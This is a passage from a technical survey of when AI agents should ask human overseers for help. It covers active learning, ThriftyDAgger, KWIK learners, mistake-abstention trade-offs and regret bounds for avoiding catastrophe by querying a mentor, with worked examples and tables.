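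The evidence from human labels is no more encouraging. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. They gave active learners up to 530 of these labels, worth about $44. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random choice. The annotators agreed only moderately, which limits how many labels any selection method can save. A language model had also already removed the irrelevant comments that an active learner could have skipped. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) relies mainly on synthetic labels, and suggests that its algorithms struggled with crowd-sourced labels because the annotators' preferences differed.

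*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a secondhand blog post about work at Google, makes a much more optimistic claim. It says that sending experts only the examples where categories overlap cut the training data by a factor of up to 10,000. Better labels may explain some of the gain, so a developer should still test any selection method against a random sample of the same size before paying for it.

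### A dangerous case that teaches little

Researchers judge an active learner by the rule it ends up with. The learner doesn't have to act on the examples it learns from, so it loses nothing by skipping a dangerous case whose answer would teach it little. A deployed agent has to act in that case, so it needs to get it right even if it learns little from the answer. If a user makes a one-off request to delete some old backups, the overseer's answer may not affect any later decision, but it could still prevent a disastrous deletion.

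The agent can account for this by adding the two values together:

net value of asking = value for this decision + value for later decisions − attention cost

The value for this decision is the value of information as the agent would calculate it for a single choice. The value for later decisions is the expected improvement in choices the agent would otherwise make without asking. Suppose a query costs 5:

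| Case | Value for this decision | Value for later decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old backups, once only | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| A small refund of a common type | 0.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| A contract with a new supplier | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A routine address change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The agent should ask about the first three. An active learner that considered only later decisions would ask about the refund and delete the backups based on its best guess. An agent that considered only the current decision would ask about the backups and learn nothing about refunds. An agent that asked whenever either value exceeded 5 would not ask about the contract.

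### Paying to see a reward

An answer's value for later decisions depends on how much work remains. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study this value on its own in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns by trial and error, but sees the reward for an action only if it asks, and each request subtracts a fixed amount from its total reward. The agent asks after choosing the action, so the information can help only with later choices. Its goal is to maximize the total reward left after these deductions, whether or not it learns the whole reward function.

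Such an agent should never query the reward in a situation it can't avoid. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position doesn't help the agent choose a move. In one of the test environments, all routes share the same path until a fork near the end, and only the two final states are worth asking about. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the reverse case, where the paths divide early. Every reward then affects which path is best, so the agent should query them all.

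Krueger and colleagues show that when an agent chooses repeatedly among the same options, it should ask for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making now, it will be worth even less in the next round, because the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer. A deployed agent can't adopt this rule unchanged, because new kinds of cases keep arriving, and a dangerous one may justify a question even on the agent's last day of deployment.

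### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

A robot that learns from people while doing a task has to consider both values. In imitation learning, the robot copies human demonstrations, but its own errors can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. In active imitation learning, it asks a person to take over in those situations and trains on what the person does. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer set a query budget for these requests, such as 1% of time steps.

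At each step the robot estimates how novel and how risky its situation is. To measure novelty, it compares the actions proposed by several versions of its policy, each trained on a different sample of the demonstrations. This is a practical substitute for checking whether the remaining rules disagree. To measure risk, it estimates its chance of failing the task from its current position. A familiar situation can still be risky, for instance when the robot has to fit a ring over a peg.

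The robot asks for help if either its novelty score or its risk score exceeds a threshold. It sets each threshold so that the score would have exceeded it on 1% of the steps seen so far. Together, the two tests can use almost twice the budget, as they did in the main experiment, where novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

In that experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Each method started with 30 demonstrations, and the interactive methods then had 10,000 steps of training in which a person could take over. With HG-DAgger, the person watched constantly and decided when to step in. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger asked for help when they predicted that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. The figures for human effort are averages per successful training attempt:

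| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Later success without help | Later success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
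| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the most capable robot, and removing either test reduced its successes by about a third. But it required more than twice as many human actions as any rival method. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person by adding the time spent switching to the time spent acting. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger burdens the person less than SafeDAgger if a switch takes at least as long as about eight actions, but less than LazyDAgger only if a switch takes at least as long as about 52. It is therefore better suited to people who must leave other work to help the robot than to people already sitting at the controls.

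The risk score, like KnowNo's target rate, does not measure how much harm a failure would do. That made little difference here, since every failure was a misplaced ring.

Hoque and colleagues also had ten people help three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, people took control 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With LazyDAgger, people took control 10.0 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. People also found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger, so they had more attention left for the game.

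## Learners that answer only when certain, and how often they abstain

ThriftyDAgger could tolerate some failures because a robot that misplaces a ring can try again. Some learning theorists have set a stricter standard, requiring every answer a learner gives on its own to be right, and study how often the learner must then ask. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the usual framework for this, known as KWIK after the paper's title.

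A KWIK learner starts with a set of hypotheses, the rules it considers possible, and assumes that one of them is true. Cases then arrive one at a time. For each case, the learner either gives an answer or abstains by saying "I don't know". If it abstains, it finds out the right answer, sometimes with random noise added. The learner has to meet two requirements:

- Every answer it gives must be within a distance ε of the truth. One worse answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ.
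- The total number of abstentions must stay within a fixed bound, however many cases arrive. Ideally the bound grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink and the problem gets larger.

If the bound is 50, for example, the query rate is at most 5% over 1,000 decisions and at most 0.005% over a million. Both requirements must hold for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary picks to cause as many abstentions as possible. This makes the framework suitable for agents, because an agent's actions affect which cases it encounters next.

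### Ruling out hypotheses

The enumeration algorithm, the most general KWIK method, is a form of disagreement-based querying. Suppose a refund agent knows only that the manager's limit is $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500. The agent abstains when the limits still possible imply different decisions, then rules out every limit that the manager's answer contradicts.

If the first request is for $250, two of the limits imply a refusal and three imply approval, so the agent asks. The manager approves, and the agent deletes the $100 and $200 limits. It can now approve a request for $280 by itself, but it has to ask about $350.

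Since the agent abstains only when hypotheses disagree, each answer rules out at least one hypothesis, but never the true one. The maximum number of abstentions is therefore one less than the number of hypotheses, which allows four abstentions here. If the limit is $500, the agent would abstain all four times on requests for $150, $250, $350 and $450 in that order.

Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that the same algorithm appears independently in active learning. The guarantees differ because of the order in which cases arrive. The earlier refund agent, which did not know the limit was $430, needed about 19 questions for 10,000 requests because the amounts were evenly spread. If the requests had risen one dollar at a time from $1, it would have needed to ask about each of the first 431.

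In the worst case, a learner with a short list of hypotheses abstains far less often than one that memorizes answers. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another always prevents them, and the learner has to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorized each result might have to abstain once on every group. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner that enumerates them abstains at most 89 times.

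### Noisy answers

When answers contain noise, the agent can't delete a hypothesis because of one contradiction, since the true hypothesis will sometimes seem wrong too. The simplest such problem is estimating the probability that a biased coin lands heads. An agent faces the same problem if it needs to know how often a supplier delivers on time and learns about one delivery from each answer. It abstains until it has enough observations, then uses their average. The number it needs is at most:

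abstentions = ln(2/δ) ÷ 2ε²

The agent needs about 740 abstentions to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01. If an overseer could tell it the true probability, one abstention would be enough.

Noise increases abstentions even more when the answer depends on several features of a case. Suppose a courier charges a fixed rate per kilogram plus a fixed rate per kilometre. After learning that sending 2 kg over 10 km costs $9, the agent can work out that 4 kg over 20 km costs $18, but it has to abstain on 1 kg over 10 km. Once it learns that this costs $7, it can price every parcel. In general, a learner without noise abstains at most d times, where d is the number of features.

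With noise, Li and colleagues' bound on abstentions grows as d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10 features and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, that is on the order of ten million abstentions, compared with ten when there is no noise. Much of the increase comes from guarding against an adversary that reacts to the learner. For cases fixed in advance, Balsubramani cites a bound proportional to d/ε², which is on the order of 1,000 in the same example. An agent's real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes, so the larger bound is a poor forecast of how many questions the agent will ask.

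A learner can also weight hypotheses instead of deleting them. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) showed that a Bayesian predictor, which shifts probability towards the hypotheses that have predicted best, can meet the KWIK requirements, with bounds that matched the best known at the time.

### Exploring an unknown environment

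Li and colleagues developed KWIK to explain why some reinforcement-learning agents explore efficiently. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels to the same destination by one of three routes. It knows three features of each stretch of road but not how much each adds to the cost. On its first trip it takes the middle route, which costs 13.

An agent that fits a plausible formula to this trip might estimate a cost of 14 for both of the other routes. It would then take the middle route forever. A KWIK learner predicts only the costs that follow from the data. It can calculate that the bottom route costs 14, because the features of that route's roads are combinations of features the learner has already seen. The top route includes a feature whose cost the learner cannot calculate, so it abstains. The agent treats the unknown cost as zero, tries the top route and discovers that it costs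 only 12.

The same reasoning works in environments where actions have uncertain effects. The agent treats each probability of moving from one state to another as a separate coin and assumes that any action it doesn't yet understand will turn out well. Its plan then either earns close to the best possible reward or takes it somewhere it will learn something. The limit on abstentions therefore also limits how many trips it makes to learn.

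The limit can still be large. With ten states and four actions, the learner has 400 probabilities to learn. Estimating them all to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes up to about 190,000 abstentions, or about 19,000 attempts, because each attempt provides an observation for ten of them.

None of this takes a person's time, because the environment supplies the answers. But the agent gets them by trying actions it doesn't understand, which is safe only if any mistake can be repaired. A teacher can provide some of the information instead. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison) combines KWIK with a framework that permits mistakes, for an agent that learns from both exploration and demonstrations.

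### Why certainty is expensive

Learners often need far less help if they are allowed to guess. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider cases described by n yes-or-no features, where exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations is positive. A learner that always answers "negative" makes one mistake, which shows it the positive case. A KWIK learner must never answer wrongly, so in the worst case it abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,048,575 times with 20 features.

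The manager who refuses one supplier out of 1,000 poses the same problem. At four minutes a query, asking about the other 999 would take her about 67 hours. That time would cost the company much more than one bad order if the refused supplier is merely slow, but the queries may be worthwhile if the supplier is a fraud and the order is very large.

This gap exists because a wrong guess can rule out many hypotheses at once. A learner that always follows the majority of its remaining hypotheses eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so with a million hypotheses it makes at most 19 mistakes. An abstention may eliminate only one, so a KWIK learner can need 999,999 abstentions. The worst-case number of mistakes never has to exceed the worst-case number of abstentions, because any KWIK learner can guess instead of abstaining, and at worst every guess is wrong.

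### Permitting a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing even one mistake removes most of the abstentions. Suppose there are a million hypotheses. For each case, the learner counts how many support each answer. If fewer than 1,000 support the minority answer, it gives the majority answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can abstain at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If it does make a mistake, the minority was right and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. The learner can then switch to enumeration and finish with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. Adjusting the threshold as it goes brings the total down from 2,000 to about 1,400. With k mistakes permitted and |H| hypotheses, the general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. For a million hypotheses, the bounds are:

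| Mistakes permitted | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,400 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

However, this learner finds out the right answer in every case, including those where it didn't abstain. A deployed agent gets this information only if its mistakes become obvious or someone checks its decisions. It couldn't learn from mistakes found only in an audit, like the copied customer records, until the audit took place. If an overseer has to check every decision, reducing abstentions saves little of the overseer's attention.

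A designer can sometimes choose what kind of mistake the learner makes. Sayedi and colleagues give a method for rules in which any one of several features makes a case positive. Suppose payments can carry 20 different warning flags, some of which always lead the manager to refuse. The agent sorts the flags into serious, harmless and unknown:

- If a payment carries a serious flag, the agent refuses it.
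- If all the flags on a payment are harmless, the agent approves it.
- If there is one unknown flag and no serious ones, the agent asks, and the answer settles that flag.
- If there are two or more unknown flags and no serious ones, the agent refuses without asking. If this is a mistake, it learns that all of those flags are harmless.

Each question settles one flag and each mistake settles at least two, so the number of questions plus twice the number of mistakes is at most 20. Every mistake is an unnecessary refusal, which the company can usually fix by making the payment later. In the supplier example, by contrast, the one permitted mistake is an order from the supplier the manager would have refused.

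The bounds in the table depend only on the number of hypotheses, but some sets are easier to learn than others of the same size. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, measure the difficulty of a particular set by the largest total of mistakes and abstentions that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner allowed a given number of mistakes. This measure extends Littlestone's dimension, which counts the mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must always answer.

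For the five refund limits, the extended dimension is four if the agent may make no mistakes and two if it may make one. With one mistake allowed, the agent approves a $250 request because three of the five limits allow it. If the manager would have refused, only $100 and $200 remain, and one question is enough to decide between them. In every case, the optimal algorithm considers each possible response, including "I don't know", and chooses the one after which the adversary can do least. With a large set of hypotheses, that calculation can become enormous.

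### When no hypothesis is true

Managers make exceptions, and a designer may leave the right rule off the list. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow the true rule to differ from one of the hypotheses in up to l cases. They prove that for some sets of hypotheses, any learner with a finite number of abstentions can be forced to make at least l mistakes. If the manager follows her refund limit except for three particular requests, an agent that eventually stops asking may get all three wrong.

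*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes a result by Szita and Szepesvári for numerical predictions. If the best hypothesis is always within a known distance Δ of the truth, a learner can still limit its abstentions, but its answers may be wrong by up to about 2Δ. For example, an agent whose best pricing formula is accurate to within $10 would have to accept errors of up to about $20.

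Gangrade and colleagues instead let the learner abstain indefinitely. They compare it with the best mistake-free rule in a given set, where rules may also abstain on hard cases. As is usual for help-seeking agents, the learner finds out the right answer only when it abstains. If its remaining rules all agree, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise gives one of their answers. A bad rule will typically make about 1/p mistakes before one of these random abstentions exposes it.

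A lower p therefore saves questions but causes more mistakes. Over T decisions, the learner can limit its mistakes to about T^μ and its extra abstentions, beyond those of the best rule, to about T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on both rates. Ignoring constants and the number of rules, an agent making a million decisions could have 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra questions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra questions. If the best rule abstains on 3% of cases, the query rate will settle near 3%, and the company will need overseers for as long as the agent runs.

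### A fixed price for each abstention

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, limit neither mistakes nor abstentions. They charge 1 for a mistake and a fixed price c, between 0 and 1, for an abstention, and try to keep the total low. The learner has K rules to choose from, each of which says when to predict and when to abstain. Over T decisions, its expected total cost exceeds that of the best rule by at most:

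√(2(c² + 1) T ln K)

The excess grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average excess per decision tends to zero. But Cortes and colleagues assume that the learner finds out the right answer only when it predicts. This fits a voice assistant that learns nothing about what the user wanted when it says it didn't understand. A help-seeking agent gets its information mainly by asking, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

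Even where the formula applies, it offers little protection against serious mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs 200 times as much as a question, as in the earlier worked example, where the loss was 1,000 and the query cost was 5. With 100 rules and 10,000 decisions, the guarantee allows an excess cost equal to about 300 mistakes. Asking about all 10,000 decisions would cost only as much as 50 mistakes. The guarantee can improve on always asking only after about 370,000 decisions. A price per abstention therefore suits frequent, minor mistakes better than rare, serious ones.

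### When the right answer changes

A finite bound on abstentions limits how many questions an agent asks in total, but not when it asks them. An agent may ask nothing for months and then ask 40 questions in a day because a customer has placed a new kind of order. A company that schedules overseers based on the agent's average query rate could be short of people that day.

The bound also depends on the right answers staying the same. Suppose the refund agent correctly concludes that the limit is $430, and the manager then lowers it to $300. The agent has no other hypotheses left, so it never abstains and keeps approving $400 refunds. The failure probability δ doesn't cover this, because it accounts only for chance when the right answers are fixed and one of the hypotheses describes them.

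Li and colleagues require the bound on abstentions to hold even when the set of hypotheses doesn't include the true one, although the answers may then be wrong. An agent with the wrong hypotheses will stop asking just as one with the right hypotheses does, so a falling query rate is not evidence that the agent has learned the right rule.

An agent can detect the problem only if it keeps asking about decisions it considers settled. If the answers contain no noise, one that contradicts every remaining hypothesis is enough. An agent that asks about a random 1% of settled decisions will make an average of 99 mistakes before it discovers the change, however common the affected cases are. It then has to start learning again, and may abstain up to the full number of times. Checking 10% of decisions would reduce the average to nine mistakes but take ten times as much human attention. Random checks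 are not enough if even one of those mistakes could be irreparable.

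## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, shows when an agent that could cause irreparable harm can become as safe as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of its decisions.

At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff for the step is the probability that the action avoids a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe.

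Most learning theorists add payoffs up instead, and are satisfied if the average loss per decision tends to zero. By that standard an average risk of one in 10,000 may look acceptable, but over 100,000 decisions it leaves only about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret over the whole run:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe

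The goal is for this total to tend to zero as the number of decisions T grows, and for the number of queries to grow sublinearly, so that the query rate also tends to zero. The designer chooses T in advance and tunes the algorithm to it, so an agent with a longer run accepts less risk per decision.

The agent never observes its payoffs. If it takes an action with a 5% risk and nothing goes wrong, it can't tell how large the risk was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoffs, and a single guarantee covers every pattern of risk that fits the assumptions.

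### Learning from similar situations

Suppose an agent in a hospital chooses between a full and a half dose of a drug, based on a blood test result between 0 and 1. The mentor is a doctor. If the doctor gives a half dose at 0.62, a half dose is probably almost as safe at 0.63. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe may differ from the mentor's by at most:

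L × distance between the two situations

The constant L measures how quickly risk can change. If L is 1, copying an answer across a distance of 0.01 adds at most one percentage point of risk. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

Without this assumption, a wrong action could be fatal even in a situation very close to a familiar one. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries can then fail, even if the mentor's rule is as simple as taking one action inside a single interval and another everywhere else. If the interval is narrow, the agent will probably act wrongly inside it before it has asked a question there. The manager who refused one supplier in 1,000 posed much the same problem.

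### Why a shrinking query rate can still fail

Local generalization isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the range of situations into many equal sections. In each section of the hospital example, a coin toss decides which dose is safe throughout. The other dose is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle. Because both doses are safe at the edges, the right dose can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk. The agent therefore learns about only one section from each query.

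With a million patients, 1,000 queries, 2,000 sections and an L of 1, at least half the sections never receive a query. The agent has to guess in those sections, and it gives about 250,000 patients the wrong dose. Each wrong dose carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 8,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is less than one in a trillion, whereas the doctor would certainly have avoided it.

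There must be more sections than the agent can ask about, but not so many that each is too narrow for a wrong action to do much harm. With a million sections, for example, even an agent that chose wrongly every time would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If queries grow more slowly than decisions, some number of sections always meets both conditions once the run is long enough. The worst-case regret then tends to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and every situation it will face in advance.

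An agent that keeps asking at a constant rate does better. If it asked about 10% of the million patients, the most damaging number of sections would be about 200,000, and its chance of causing a catastrophe would be about 27%.

### Following a learned policy and asking about unfamiliar cases

No real doctor's dosing rule switches back and forth 2,000 times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with limited flexibility. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible combination of actions. Dosing rules with one cut-off, where the doctor halves the dose above a certain test result, have a VC dimension of 1. For any single test result, some of these rules give a full dose and others a half dose, but for two different test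 results, no rule gives a half dose at the lower one and a full dose at the higher.

If the class has a finite VC dimension, the result also requires a limit on the adversary, which may choose the probabilities of the next situation but can't concentrate them on a few possibilities. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the adversary may choose the situations exactly.

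The algorithm keeps a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the class, with a weight on each. At each step:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent queries the mentor whatever the situation, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and this policy proposes an action.
3. The agent finds the closest stored case in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is too far away, it queries the mentor and stores the answer. If the case is close enough, it takes the action.

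The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each one can do. If the agent makes a million decisions and each situation is described by one number, it accepts a stored case only within a distance of 0.0001, so a mistake adds at most 0.0001 × L to the risk. Unlike a KWIK learner, which is never allowed to give a seriously wrong answer, this agent can choose the wrong action many times if each mistake is mild enough.

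### How many questions this takes

Let n be the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The exponent for queries is below 1, so the query rate tends to zero, but it does so extremely slowly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, later reduced the number of queries to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), in exchange for regret that falls slightly more slowly. The rates work out as follows:

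| Dimensions | Query rate over a million decisions, 2024 | Decisions needed for a 1% rate, 2024 | Query rate over a million decisions, 2025 | Decisions needed for a 1% rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10¹² | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 25% | 10²⁰ | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 72% | 10⁸⁴ | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The algorithms query at random at these rates whatever the situation, and they also ask about unfamiliar cases. A real agent running them would therefore ask at least this often on average, even outside the worst case. A designer could lower the random rate, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

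Even if the agent asks all these questions, it may not be safe after a million decisions. With ten dimensions, the 2024 bound on regret is then about 0.5, which would allow a roughly even chance of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The theorem describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, so it gives a company no reason to expect that supervision will soon take little human time.

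The cause is the number of stored cases the agent needs. To have a case within about 0.1 of every possible situation, the agent needs around ten cases in one dimension and around ten billion in ten dimensions. Most agents' situations probably take more than ten numbers to describe.

In one dimension, Plaut and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm with explicit constants in its bounds. The agent divides the range into narrow buckets, asks once in each bucket it encounters and reuses the answer. After it has used a bucket many times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half without an answer. For a dosing rule with one cut-off and an L of 1, the agent can keep the added risk of catastrophe over a million patients to one percentage point with at most 100,000 questions, a query rate of 10%. For 100 million patients, it needs at most a million questions, or 1%. These limits hold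 for any order of patients. In theory, then, people can supervise a very simple decision by answering questions about a small share of cases, provided the agent makes that decision a very large number of times.

Most of these bounds concern the expected number of queries, but overseers may need a firm limit. Plaut and colleagues show that a designer can add one without losing the guarantee. If an agent is expected to make g queries in T decisions, the designer can set a budget of √(gT) queries, and the chance that the agent will need more is at most √(g/T). With an expected query rate of 1%, the budget covers 10% of decisions, and the chance of exceeding it is at most 10%. Both percentages tend to zero as T grows.

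### When actions change what happens next

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and its regret compares its actions with the mentor's in the same situations. Most agents also have work to do, and their actions affect which situations they face later. The 2025 paper covers an agent that tries to earn reward in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. Nobody resets the agent, and it may never see exactly the same situation twice.

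Plaut and colleagues use a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, to show why regret needs a different definition when mistakes cannot be undone. If the agent chooses badly, every later action is equally poor, so comparing it with the mentor only in the situations the agent reaches would show no fault in its later behaviour. They therefore compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, including in the better situations the mentor would have reached.

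The same algorithm works here unchanged, because avoiding catastrophe in the earlier sense also keeps the agent close to the mentor's path. Let R be the bound on the agent's total extra risk over T steps. The agent loses at most T × R in reward from being in worse situations than the mentor, since one early departure may reduce its reward at every later step. It loses at most another R from choosing worse actions in those situations. As R tends to zero, so does the average loss per step. If only the average risk per step tended to zero, R could stay large and the result would give no useful bound on the lost reward.

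Local generalization now has to apply to consequences, so if the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby situation, the probabilities of what happens next must be almost the same as if the mentor had acted. The mentor's policy must again belong to a known, limited class. If the result relies on a finite VC dimension, each action must also have somewhat unpredictable results, which rules out many software environments.

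Both the regret and the number of queries grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Over a million steps in ten dimensions, the bound allows an average loss of about 53% of the maximum reward, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start, so that its own queries would not have to cover the whole range of situations. That could save overseers a great deal of time, since many companies already have records of how their staff handled similar cases.

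### Bayesian learners that ask a mentor

A learner can use probabilities for what its mentor might do, instead of measuring distance, to decide when to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an agent that considers many possible mentor policies and updates their probabilities after each answer. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading policy assigns to that action, and it queries the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose the only actions are approving and refusing a request, and one leading policy approves with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. The agent approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

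Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of these query probabilities is finite, even over an endless run. The number of queries therefore grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of decisions, however many dimensions the situations have. For a million decisions, this upper bound would be a query rate of 1% if we ignore constant factors, but those factors can be enormous.

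In the simulation, an agent chose restaurant features for the clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible mentor policies. It asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. About five-eighths of the steps required no decision, so the agent asked on about 4% of the steps that did. If the agent starts by treating all the policies as equally likely, the bound allows asking at every step until the run exceeds about 10⁵⁰ steps. The low query rate is therefore a result of this simulation, where the policies were easy to tell apart, and does not follow from the theorem.

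A Bayesian agent can also try to outperform its mentors. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an idealized agent that has always received rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold, and also at random times to learn from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps, and that the share of steps it hands over tends to zero.

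That share can also fall slowly. The random handovers become rarer but longer, because the agent has to see the delayed effects of what the mentor does. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), around the millionth step a handover starts with a probability of 1% and lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time. Each handover also takes far more of a person's time than answering one question, so a trusted AI would make sense as the mentor, which the paper allows.

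### Whether real agents meet the assumptions

If the designer's class of policies leaves out the mentor's, the distance check still limits the harm of each mistake, but there is no longer a limit on how many mistakes the agent makes. If it makes 10,000 mistakes that each add a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe, its chance of causing one is about 63%. The agent designed by Cohen and colleagues also depends on having the true policy among its candidates.

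Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor always takes the same action in the same situation, but real overseers don't. The random queries may reveal that the mentor's policy has changed, but no theorem limits the harm the agent does before then. Cohen and colleagues allow a mentor who acts partly at random or responds to earlier events, as long as one of the candidate policies describes this behaviour. Even a perfectly consistent mentor can be unsafe, and the agent's risk only approaches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

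Measuring distance is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In the PocketOS case, a command to delete a test volume and a command to delete the live one might have differed by a single identifier. A measure based on the commands' text would treat them as nearly identical, so L would have to be huge, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to place the two spots far apart. But a designer who can build such a measure already knows a lot about which cases are dangerous. Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

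All these models also assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that having a human supervise every deployed system may be impractical, so they consider an agent with no mentor. The agent has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each situation it either follows that policy or does nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches it nothing. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent can achieve sublinear regret by following its policy only when the situation is familiar enough to keep a possible loss tolerable and past results don't already show that acting is harmful.

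Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is far from anything familiar, so the agent's only safe choice in that case is never to act. The approach also requires a harmless way to do nothing. A purchasing agent can usually delay an order for a day, but a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through an operation.

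## Spending a fixed number of questions during reinforcement learning

Plaut and colleagues consider agents that learn only from their mentor's answers. If mistakes can be repaired, an agent can also learn from the results of its own actions, so it needs a mentor mainly to learn faster. In action advising, a student agent practises a task by trial and error while a teacher that already knows the task may tell it what to do on at most B steps. The student takes the advised action and learns from the result, as it would if it had chosen the action itself.

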